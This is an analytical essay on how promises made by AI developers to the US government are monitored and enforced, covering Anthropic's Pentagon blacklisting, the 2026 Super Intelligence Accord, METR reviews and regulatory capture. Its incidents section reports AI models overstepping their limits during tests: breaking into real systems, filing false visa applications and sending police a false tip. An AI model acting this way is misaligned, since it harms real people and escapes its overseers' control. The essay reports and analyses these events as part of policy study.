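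The other law, passed in 2018, defines supply chain risk more broadly. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington cited an active military conflict in refusing to suspend the designation under this law while it considered the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 it upheld the designation two to one. Judge Katsas, who also wrote the *Changji* opinion, held that the government did not need to show that Anthropic had a bad motive. Whether Anthropic was a risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", he wrote in a passage quoted by Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

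Katsas also rejected the retaliation claim. In his view, the department excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on AI regulation. He worried that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down during military operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

The refusal explains why the department would stop buying Claude, but not why Trump barred the housing finance regulator from using it or why Hegseth told contractors to cut all commercial ties with the company. Lin's account fits those wider measures better. Katsas was reviewing only the narrower exclusion from the department's supply chain, where the government's case was much stronger.

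The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, filed the only outside brief for the government in the Washington case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, it defended the department's position, arguing that a company cannot expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". That is a good reason for the department to find another supplier. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, objected to the label itself. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". If she is right, the ruling makes the next threat more credible, because a contractor can no longer assume that a court would block it.

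On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by November 20. That day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings favourable to the executive branch. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force. Anthropic says its blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business.

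Even if Hegseth had accepted the two restrictions, Anthropic would have struggled to hold him to them. Lin found that the usage policy was purely contractual, and that the company had no technical way to enforce it and could not directly see how the department used Claude.

### How quickly companies complied, and for how long

| Case | Time to comply | How long it lasted | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
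| Family viewing | About five months from Wiley's meeting | 14 months until the first ruling against it; code gone by 1983 | Any viewer |
| Law-firm deals | Six days for Paul, Weiss | No clear end date | The firms, and officials if the firms reported their hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Immediate, at launch | 13 days | Officials, who knew the partners' names |
| British testing | Before the request became public | At least 17 days | The British institute, which knew what it had not received |
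| Pentagon contract | Anthropic refused within two days | No promise | Not applicable |

The two AI requests got very quick results, partly because companies only had to wait. Waiting needs no new staff or systems, and it is easy to check whether a tester has a model. The law firms promised years' worth of work, which is much harder to measure.

OpenAI's 13 days of restraint are very weak evidence of how long such promises last, because the government released the company while it was still complying. The government also dropped the British request within weeks.

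### Tim Wu's defence of threats

In *Agency Threats* (2011), Tim Wu defended rule by threats for industries that are changing fast. A formal rule can take years, and the technology may have changed by the time the agency finishes it. If the agency does nothing in the meantime, harmful practices may become entrenched. A warning lets officials act early and back down easily if they are wrong. Wu thought that threats suited periods of high uncertainty, and that agencies should turn to ordinary lawmaking once they understood the industry better.

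AI in 2026 fits his description well, and the GPT-5.6 request is a good example for his side. A rule on staged releases would have come long after the model was obsolete. The request gave CAISI time to test the model before its public release, while about 20 organisations could use it. Lutnick's formal order two weeks earlier had left Anthropic's customers worldwide with no access.

Brito replied that agencies that rule by threat escape both public comment and review by a judge. Public comment helps officials avoid mistakes, which are more likely when they know little about an industry. If the White House had consulted openly before cutting off British testers, someone would surely have pointed out that an ally would lose early warning of dangerous models. Wu's supporters could answer that the White House corrected itself in under three weeks, which no agency could have done with a formal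 rule.

Wu's argument is persuasive as long as the threats are temporary. OpenAI accepted the June limit on that understanding, while it worked with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases". Three months later officials were still making private requests, although the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, put some voluntary commitments in writing. Private requests also make it harder to notice whether officials are going easier on a favoured company.

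Officials could keep most of the speed of informal requests and still answer part of Brito's objection by publishing each request with the power they are relying on and the request's expiry date, which would take only a page. OpenAI itself disclosed the June request on the day it launched the preview, but the public learned of the September request because sources talked to Politico.

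## Monitoring: how anyone would know whether a promise is kept

If officials published every request they made, the public would know what companies had promised but not what the companies did afterwards. Finding that out takes four steps:

- someone turns the promise into a test that the company could fail
- someone gets access to the evidence
- whoever sees the evidence reports to a person with the power to act
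- that person acts

In the inequality for when keeping a promise is worthwhile, the test, the access and the report determine p, the chance that officials detect a breach. The variable r represents the decision to act.

A failure at any step hides the breach, so the chances of success at each step multiply. Suppose again that a hypothetical promise costs $50 million to keep, the possible loss for breaking it is $300 million, and r is 0.4. Suppose also that there is a 0.9 chance that the promise is clear enough to test, a 0.5 chance that the tester sees the evidence, and a 0.6 chance that the report reaches someone who can act. Then p is 0.27, and the threat is enough to enforce a promise that costs at most about $32 million. Perfectly clear wording would raise that limit only to $36 million. If better access increased the tester's chance of seeing the evidence from 0.5 to 0.9, the limit would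 be about $58 million, and the company would keep its promise because doing so costs less than that.

### Promises with and without inspectors

For years, nobody outside the American chemical industry checked whether companies kept the promises they made under a programme called Responsible Care. The industry's trade association required every member to join in the late 1980s, after the gas leak at Bhopal in India had killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes on pollution and safety, but the association set no explicit penalty for not following them.

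*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions: The Chemical Industry's Responsible Care Program* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the program's members with other chemical firms from 1987 to 1996. It used federal data on toxic releases from some 3,600 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms, and measured each firm against others of similar size in the same line of business. Members cut their pollution more slowly than non-members.

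Members may have differed from other firms in ways unrelated to the programme. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), using data from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that members' plants emitted about 16% more air pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants owned by non-members. Perhaps membership reassured regulators and neighbours who would otherwise have pressed harder for cuts in emissions.

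Jodi Short and Michael Toffel's *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) looked for conditions in which such promises do change conduct. It studied US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Under an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) policy, a company that finds its own violation, reports it promptly and fixes it can escape much of the usual penalty. Facilities that use the policy also present themselves as self-policing, and the study examined which of them really were.

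Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to if they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor compliance record.

The finding about threats does not fit easily with the inequality, in which a likelier or larger punishment can only help. A manager who commits under threat may want only to satisfy the inspector, or the facilities that volunteered without a threat may have been more motivated from the start. Nobody assigned the threats at random, so the study cannot fully separate the two explanations.

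Anthropic made its June promises under a very explicit threat, and neither side has described any close inspection since. Going by Short and Toffel's results, both facts point to weak follow-through. Anthropic's earlier testing with the government may count in its favour.

### Watching hundreds of agreements at once

The US government already monitors companies' security promises in another field, foreign investment. When a foreign buyer wants to acquire an American business, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies led by the Treasury, can approve the deal on condition that the companies sign a security agreement. They might promise to keep the foreign owner's staff away from customers' data. Officials check compliance through regular reports, site visits and outside auditors paid by the company. By the end of 2022 they were monitoring more than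 200 agreements and similar conditions.

Staffing has been a persistent weakness. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2018 that the committee's workload had grown by 55% between 2011 and 2016 while its staff had grown by 11%. The GAO's *Foreign Investment in the U.S.* (2024) found that the committee had no documented process for deciding promptly how to respond to a breach. Even a thorough inspector could therefore report a breach to agencies that had not agreed on what to do about it.

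A response to a breach can take years. T-Mobile, whose largest shareholder is Germany's Deutsche Telekom, signed a security agreement in 2018 when it was merging with Sprint, a rival mobile operator. Between August 2020 and June 2021, it failed to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data and did not report some of the incidents promptly. The committee announced a $60 million penalty in August 2024, about three years later.

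T-Mobile broke a promise, similar to Anthropic's, to tell the government quickly about security problems. But T-Mobile's agreement was signed and carried a legal penalty, and named agencies were responsible for checking compliance. Lutnick has only one such bargain with Anthropic to monitor, so staffing should be less of a problem, provided someone at the Commerce Department has been assigned to monitor it.

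### The 2023 White House pledges

The Biden administration collected safety pledges from AI developers without arranging for anyone to monitor them. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists the first seven signatories, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The companies promised to have independent experts help test models before release, to share information on attempts to get around safeguards, and to protect their model weights from theft. Nine more companies joined over the following year.

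Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had to write their own tests for *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They used the pledges' wording to split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, then scored 16 companies on each. A company earned a point only if material it had published by December 31, 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described.

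| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Average of all 16 companies | 53% |
| Highest (OpenAI) | 83% |
| Lowest (Apple, which signed only in July 2024) | 13% |
| Average for protecting model weights | 17% |

Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. Some of them hardly develop models, and others may guard their weights well without publishing how, since a detailed account would help thieves. The scores measure disclosure at least as much as conduct. Publishing more only partly helps to verify promises like this one, and an inspector who could examine a company's security without publishing every detail would find out more.

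Wang and colleagues also could not tell which actions the pledges had caused. They recommended that companies report publicly, six months after making a commitment, on what they had done and whether they would have done it anyway. For Anthropic's June promises, that report would be due on December 30, 2026.

The scores are now two years old, and disclosure has improved since then. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. Anthropic publishes long reports on the risks of its models and lets outsiders review parts of them. The pledges survived the change of president, although Biden's later executive order on AI did not.

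### Four layers of control and no penalty

Six developers gave the White House a new set of promises on September 29, 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Elon Musk's xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Their White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI, calls for four layers of control:

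- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, in training and in use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the controls as well
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them

This improves on the 2023 pledges because the companies now promise to have someone check. But the reports go to the board, and Mascellino describes no duty to publish them or send them to the government, so the people most likely to learn of a failure are the directors of the company that failed. Directors can act, and may have good reason to, but they also answer to shareholders who want the next model released.

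The Accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) describes what they agreed to.

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
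| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

A company can meet the auditor deadline just by signing a contract, because the auditor has no deadline for finishing any work. The auditors are also due a month before the minimum standards they might audit against. The last commitment is only that each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by then, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, so a company that misses the date has not clearly broken its promise.

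The Accord has no penalty for breaking it. Trump called it "morally binding", and Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The FTC, whose chair, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the task force, may come closest to enforcing it. If a company falsely told the public that it had an independent auditor, the FTC could treat that as deception. A company that hired a friendly auditor and ignored the findings would be much harder to catch.

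### What an outside evaluator can establish

Anthropic already lets METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, review its work. METR's reviews in October and November 2026 are the best public evidence of what an auditor under the Accord might achieve.

The October review covered the risk that Anthropic's models would cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic had rated that risk low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

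METR based this view on a single document, Anthropic's internal version of the report. That version included examples missing from the public one, which led the reviewers to conclude that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside. But a reviewer who reads only the company's own account can find gaps in the argument and is unlikely to find facts the company left out. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, though it did neither.

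METR's access then improved. On October 15 Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get nearly the same access as its own risk team. It gave up its veto over what they publish but kept a right to redact. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying the cuts protected information that could help competitors. METR could disclose that its findings relied partly on redacted evidence, and it listed the kinds of evidence missing, but readers still have to take the conclusions largely on trust.

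METR does use its freedom to disagree. Its review of Anthropic's February 2026 report, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. Its November review of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the risk had been low in July but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR could only publish that opinion. Anthropic writes the thresholds, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among its policy changes.

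*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small, too close to Anthropic socially, and dependent on access that the company can withdraw. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a building that also hosts some of them. Its published disagreements are a fair answer to the charge that it goes easy on Anthropic, but they do not address the company's power to withdraw access. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the officials who supervise banks from inside, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

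Collecting records for an outside evaluator can show a company what its own search missed. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by using AI to search about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what the models did. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth break-in, from January. Staff noticed the missing set in August while they were collecting records to give the evaluator METR. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and had Claude read the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, but found nothing else as serious.

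Anthropic runs filters that stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported a longer lapse, in which those filters did not run on its contractors' 133 million chats from May 2025 to April 2026. The public learned of it in August 2026 from Anthropic's own risk report. No outsider testing the public product could have noticed, just as nobody outside Microsoft noticed for months that its browser screen was missing.

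None of METR's reviews checked the June promises. METR's staff might be able to see whether someone at Anthropic had learned of a serious jailbreak, but they would also need to know whether a government official had received a notice. CAISI knows which notices arrived but cannot see the jailbreaks that Anthropic did not report. The two could quickly check the promise to report serious jailbreaks by comparing dated lists of jailbreaks and notices, but nobody has announced such an arrangement.

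### The June promises in December 2026

The closest thing to an official verdict is Lutnick's remark in September that Anthropic had done what officials asked, but he gave no details. In the table, "partly kept" means that public evidence confirms some of a promise, not that Anthropic broke the rest.

| Promise | Status in early December | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Early government access to models | Partly kept | The dates each model reached officials and the public |
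| Notice of significant jailbreaks and misuse | Not publicly known | Matching lists from Anthropic and the government |
| Threat reports to officials before publication | Not publicly known | The date officials received each report |
| Joining the vulnerability clearinghouse | Not publicly known | A list of participants |
| Joint research, with staff and computing power | Not publicly known | The amount provided and used |
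| Work towards a common industry standard | Partly kept | A published standard and Anthropic's contributions to it |
| Jailbreak severity framework | Partly kept | A final version that other developers use |

**Early access.** There is fairly good indirect evidence that Anthropic is keeping this promise. The White House asked it to keep new models from British testers until US officials had tested them, and is unlikely to have done so unless Anthropic was giving officials those models. But neither side seems to have published how many days US officials had for testing, or whether their access was any more "expanded" than before June. The promise also doesn't specify who decides which models qualify, so failing to show officials a model might not count as a breach.

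**Jailbreaks and misuse.** A lack of public notices is not evidence of a breach here, because a company should not publish a working jailbreak before fixing it. Anthropic published at least one threat intelligence report in the autumn, which covered attempts to misuse Claude for biological weapons. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply in which Amodei cited the report. Anthropic or the government could settle in one sentence whether officials saw it before publication.

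CAISI could test this promise without waiting for Anthropic's records. When the pause on Fable 5 ended, Anthropic opened a programme for reporting jailbreaks of the model on HackerOne, a platform where security researchers report flaws to companies. If CAISI found a serious jailbreak, it could ask an independent researcher to submit it and see how soon Anthropic notified the government. Regulators use a similar method when they send undercover shoppers to check whether stores sell alcohol to children. A few such tests a year would give a better estimate of p than meetings would.

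There seems to be no public figure for the staff or computing power that Anthropic has provided for joint research, so outsiders cannot tell whether its contribution is large or token. The company could publish a rough total for the year without revealing much to competitors.

Anthropic promised only to work towards a common standard, so almost any effort would count as keeping the promise. It signed the Accord, whose signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The first minimum standards, which concern each company's internal controls, are due at the end of January. Anthropic had also offered to contribute tests and tools that the government could use on every developer's models, but there is no public account of what it has handed over. Five other companies signed the Accord without having had an export order lifted, so Anthropic's signature is weak evidence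 that the June bargain changed its behaviour.

**The severity framework.** This was meant to spare everyone another argument like the one in June over Amazon's jailbreak. Anthropic proposed to score each jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily someone could find or obtain it

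Amazon, Microsoft and Google were among the partners drafting the framework. Anthropic said it would begin countermeasures immediately for the most severe jailbreaks and was creating a team to watch the reporting channels around the clock. It expected to share more details "soon". The HackerOne programme started, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* also reported, but no finished framework seems to have followed by early December.

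The delay also matters for Anthropic's promise to report "significant" jailbreaks. A score above an agreed number would be a good definition of "significant", but the June draft set no such number and did not say who does the scoring. On Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would have scored low on the first criterion because weaker models found the same flaws. Officials who believed it unlocked the model's full abilities would have scored it high. A shared form would have helped by showing exactly where they disagreed, but someone would still have had to decide who was right.

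### Incidents after July and the federal response

The most serious problems to emerge after the controls came off were not jailbreaks. They came from models acting on their own during tests.

| Disclosed | What happened | Who found it |
|---|---|---|
| July 30 | Claude models broke into real systems in three cases | Anthropic |
| August 4 | Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 test runs | UK AI Security Institute |
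| September 9 | A fourth break-in, from January | Anthropic |
| October 8–9 | A test model filed 20 US visa applications, and a Claude model sent police a false tip about a homicide | Anthropic |

In the British tests, the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the filters that Fable 5 uses against cyberattacks were off. Anthropic acknowledged in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that the model's actions had affected real people and organisations. OpenAI and Meta also disclosed tests in which their models reached systems outside the test environment.

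Anthropic found most of its incidents itself, so the public depends on the company to look for them and to describe what it finds. Its descriptions have varied. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributed the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models, one of them a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. But according to a critic's list in Mowshowitz, Anthropic had told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, and later walked the letter back. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled this better.

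There is no public sign that the State Department knew an AI had sent the visa applications until Anthropic called on October 8. The model had filed one in May and 19 in August through a public form on the department's website. Officials told Curi, Caputo and Fried (*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, 2026) that nobody had processed the applications and that the model had not hacked any of the department's systems. Anthropic had discovered the incidents in late September, at least a week before it reported them.

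It is doubtful whether the June promises covered any of this. Anthropic's published list mentions jailbreaks and misuse, which are things people do to a model. Lutnick's version includes a duty to report "any malicious activity", which might cover a model that files false visa applications, if a model can act maliciously. Anthropic reported the incidents anyway, which is to its credit, though checking its compliance with the June text would not show this.

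On October 9 the leaders of the administration's task force demanded that all AI companies disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional", they wrote. Curi and colleagues pointed out that the leaders named no law requiring this and no penalty for refusing. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called the demand a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the developers.

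The task force held its first official meeting on October 15 and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. It asked the President's science advisers for a report on AI risks, including "model control and accountability", according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who had written the memorandum calling Anthropic a security threat, was assigned to build a system for companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

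If Michael's system works, it could get known problems reported to someone who can act on them. It would also give every developer the same duty that Anthropic took on alone in June. Short and Toffel's finding about competitors suggests that a shared duty would help, since a company has less reason to cut corners when its rivals are under the same scrutiny.

The Commerce Department is not known to have threatened a new licence requirement over any of these incidents. In June, officials had shut down two models over one disputed jailbreak. When they learned in the autumn that Claude models had broken into real systems and sent false information to government offices, they responded with a stern statement. There are good reasons for the difference, since the incidents had happened in tests and had stopped, and Anthropic had reported most of them itself. Still, a company trying to estimate r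 from these events would struggle to link the severity of the response to the seriousness of the problem.

Leniency towards a company that reports itself is sensible, but the EPA wrote down its discount in advance, and the task force has not written down what leniency it would give. With the probabilities used at the start of this section, hiding an incident has an expected cost of about $32 million (0.27 × 0.4 × $300 million). A company that expects reporting to cost it $40 million in lost customers and angry officials would lose less by staying quiet. Officials could change that by promising that no company will lose its models over an incident it reports within, say, three days and then fixes.

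## Political capture and changes of government

Officials who are lenient with a company that reports its own incidents may leave office, and their successors may ignore the arrangement. Officials may also be lenient for worse reasons, such as a lobbyist's friendship with their boss. A company deciding whether to keep a promise has to allow for both, because either can change r, the chance that the government acts on a breach it has detected, or a, the chance that the restriction returns whatever the company does.

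### What counts as capture

Most discussions of capture go back to the economist George Stigler, who argued in a 1971 article that regulation is "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in that article.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that later writers diagnosed capture far too easily, often just because some company had gained from a rule. They ask anyone alleging capture to provide:

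- an account of the public interest that critics could show to be wrong
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
- deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the shift

Besides a motive, their definition requires someone to push regulation away from the public interest "consistently or repeatedly", so one bad decision hardly qualifies. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket defining the public interest by the aims that Congress has written into law.

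This test was designed for industries, but officials can also use a power to benefit themselves or their party. A revocable sanction can therefore go wrong because the company gets the enforcer to be lenient, a rival influences the enforcer's decisions, or officials use their leverage for unrelated ends. It can also lose its force when a new government has other priorities. The invented company from earlier spends $50 million a year to keep its promise, and the threat gives it reason to spend up to $60 million. It would stop complying in all these cases.

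| What happens | What changes | Promise's cost | Highest cost the threat supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's lobbyists win over the enforcer | r falls from 0.4 to 0.2 | $50m | $30m |
| A rival makes a new restriction likelier whatever the company does | a rises from 0 to 0.2 | $50m | $48m |
| Officials also demand an unrelated favour worth $15m | c rises | $65m | $60m |
| A new government has other priorities | r falls from 0.4 to 0.1 | $50m | $15m |

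If the lobbying in the first row costs $5 million, the company expects to lose $35 million by lobbying and breaking its promise, compared with $50 million by keeping it.

The case in the last row need not involve wrongdoing, because voters may have wanted the change. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, describe research on American mine safety by Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer, who found that political appointees affected how regulators acted, beyond the industry's influence. So if enforcement weakens after an election, the industry didn't necessarily cause it.

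### Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Juniper

In January 2024 Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) agreed to buy Juniper Networks for $14 billion. The two companies were the second- and third-largest American suppliers of wireless networks for large organisations, and together with the market leader, Cisco, they controlled over 70% of the market. The Justice Department sued to stop the purchase in January 2025, then settled in June, less than two weeks before the trial.

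A group of states later obtained documents and testimony about how this happened. *Order Granting Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes what they found, and neither HPE nor the department seriously disputes most of it.

HPE had hired three well-connected advisers. William Levi had recommended candidates for senior posts at the department after the 2024 election. Mike Davis was a friend of Gail Slater, who ran the department's Antitrust Division. Davis had publicly praised the lawsuit before lobbying against it. Arthur Schwartz reportedly had connections to the Vice President and the director of the CIA.

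Slater's staff told HPE that its first offer, a licence for some of Juniper's software, was inadequate. They wanted HPE to sell Juniper's wireless business. On June 4 one of Slater's deputies, William Rinner, said in a speech, "We do not plan to hash out merger settlements over martinis." HPE then appealed to more senior officials, Chad Mizelle and Stanley Woodward, and had a deal before the end of the month. It agreed to license the software and sell a product line called Instant On, which one expert estimated had about 0.1% of the market. HPE also sent the department a draft of the public statement explaining the settlement, and according to Rinner, officials made only one significant change to it.

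In July the department fired Rinner and Roger Alford, Slater's principal deputy, for what it called insubordination. Alford testified that he later heard they were being punished for objecting to the settlement. He also said Slater had told him that Davis threatened to "destroy" her job if she did not approve the settlement, though this account is second-hand. Slater left in February 2026.

HPE says it went to the staff's superiors because the staff kept changing their position and ignored the deal's benefits for national security. Intelligence officials did support the purchase. The government might also have lost at trial. The merged company would have had about 27% of the market, below the 30% at which courts generally presume that a merger is illegal, and the division's staff may have advised against suing.

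By Carpenter and Moss's test, the evidence that HPE softened the enforcer's position is strong but incomplete. Antitrust law supplies a measure of the public interest, the settlement was far weaker than the staff had demanded, and HPE clearly lobbied for it. It is harder to show that the lobbying caused the change, because fear of losing the case and advice from intelligence officials could have led to a similar deal. The evidence also covers only one settlement, so it can't establish a pattern.

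HPE also offered the department an "Invest in America" plan unrelated to the case, with more than $70 billion of domestic spending over five years and commitments on visas and American jobs. The plan would not have made wireless networks cheaper. Slater objected to it, according to Alford, and the department left it out of the settlement. HPE says there is no side deal.

### What the judge could do about it

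Congress passed the Tunney Act in 1974 partly because of a similar scandal. The Nixon administration had settled a merger case against the conglomerate ITT, which had allegedly offered to help pay for the Republican convention. The act requires a judge to review each settlement and companies to disclose their contacts with officials about it.

Judge Casey Pitts let twelve states and the District of Columbia take part in his review and gather evidence for almost three months. He found that HPE and the Justice Department had each violated the act. HPE had not disclosed several contacts, including Schwartz's with senior officials at the Justice Department, the CIA and the Defense Department. The Justice Department had told the public that a trial was the only alternative it had considered, when it had also considered making HPE sell off much more.

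Pitts approved the settlement anyway on August 12, 2026. He wrote that he could not reject it solely because of how the two sides had reached it. If he refused, the department might drop the lawsuit, and the merger would go ahead with no conditions. He also found that the disclosure failures had done no harm, because the states had uncovered the missing facts.

In his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement in Response to Court Approval*, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the court had approved the deal "under duress" after the administration threatened to dismiss the case. Pitts had written in the order only that the administration might dismiss it. An HPE spokesperson called the disclosure problems "procedural and non-prejudicial", Anderson reported. According to Daily Journal's *HPE-Juniper ruling raises questions about future of Tunney Act* (2026), legal experts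 asked whether the Tunney Act still had any practical effect.

That may be too pessimistic, because without the act the states would have had no proceeding to join and the public would know much less. But Pitts could not force an unwilling government to litigate. A judge reviewing a bargain like Anthropic's would have the same difficulty if officials had lost interest in enforcing it.

### An AI order withdrawn after a year

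Rytr sells an AI writing assistant whose features included drafting customer reviews. In 2024 the FTC accused the company of giving people a tool for deceiving consumers, because some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews. Rytr settled, and on December 16 the FTC issued an order banning it from offering any AI service for writing reviews or testimonials.

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told the FTC to review all its orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The FTC cancelled the Rytr order on December 22, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025). The order had lasted just over a year. Inside Privacy described the cancellation as the FTC's first action to implement the plan.

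The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* gives legal reasons as well as political ones. The original complaint never alleged that anyone had published a false review written with Rytr, or that the company knew of one. Chairman Andrew Ferguson made much the same argument when he dissented in September 2024, before the election and ten months before the plan. He wrote that the FTC's theory would also condemn makers of pencils and printers.

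His dissent makes capture an unlikely explanation. Rytr benefited, and AI companies generally had reason to welcome the plan, but there is no public evidence that Rytr lobbied for the reversal. The simplest explanation is that the commissioners who had always opposed the order gained control. Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025) notes that only two of the five seats were filled, both by Republicans.

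The procedure made the reversal easy. The FTC normally has to tell a company about a proposed change to its order and give it 30 days to respond, but Rytr waived that right. The people the order was supposed to protect had no similar right to object, so a company under an administrative order needs only a sympathetic majority of commissioners to have it lifted.

Future FTC orders may depend even more on elections. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*, a Supreme Court decision has made the agency as beholden to the White House as the Justice Department is.

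### Police decrees that never reached a judge's signature

Louisville's leaders signed a proposed consent decree with the Justice Department in December 2024, a few weeks before President Biden left office. It contained dozens of changes to police policy and training, WKMS (2026) reported. In May 2025, before a judge had entered this decree or the one proposed for Minneapolis, the new administration moved to dismiss both cases.

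The U.S. Department of Justice argued that its predecessors had wrongly treated statistical disparities as proof of intentional discrimination and had relied on incomplete data. Kristen Clarke, who had run the department's Civil Rights Division under Biden, replied that the findings also drew on body camera footage and information from officers. A judge dismissed the Minneapolis case that month. Judge Benjamin Beaton dismissed the Louisville case on December 31, writing that responsibility for the police "must remain with the city's elected representatives", according to Newsday.

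Louisville had not asked the federal government to give up its power to enforce police reforms. According to Louisville Public Media (2025), the mayor said the city would carry out all the planned reforms anyway and hire an outside monitor. So this was not capture, because the police had not made their enforcer more lenient. The federal government gave up the power because it disagreed with how the last administration had used it. A researcher who thinks the old policy saved lives may still find that deplorable.

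Decrees already in force are harder to abandon. WCCB Charlotte's *Justice Dept. moves to cancel police reform settlements* reported that the administration was also reviewing more than a dozen of these and would have to persuade a judge to end each one. Louisville's decree would have had the same protection if a judge had entered it in time. Beaton stressed at a hearing that the city's replacement plan is voluntary, so it depends on the mayor and his successors, much as the June promises depend on Anthropic's managers.

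Minneapolis was in a stronger position because it already had a separate, court-enforced agreement with the state of Minnesota, which Washington could not cancel.

### Did a rival steer the June order?

Amazon, whose warning set off the June dispute, had conflicting interests in the outcome. It owns part of Anthropic, supplies it with computing power, and develops AI models that compete with Claude.

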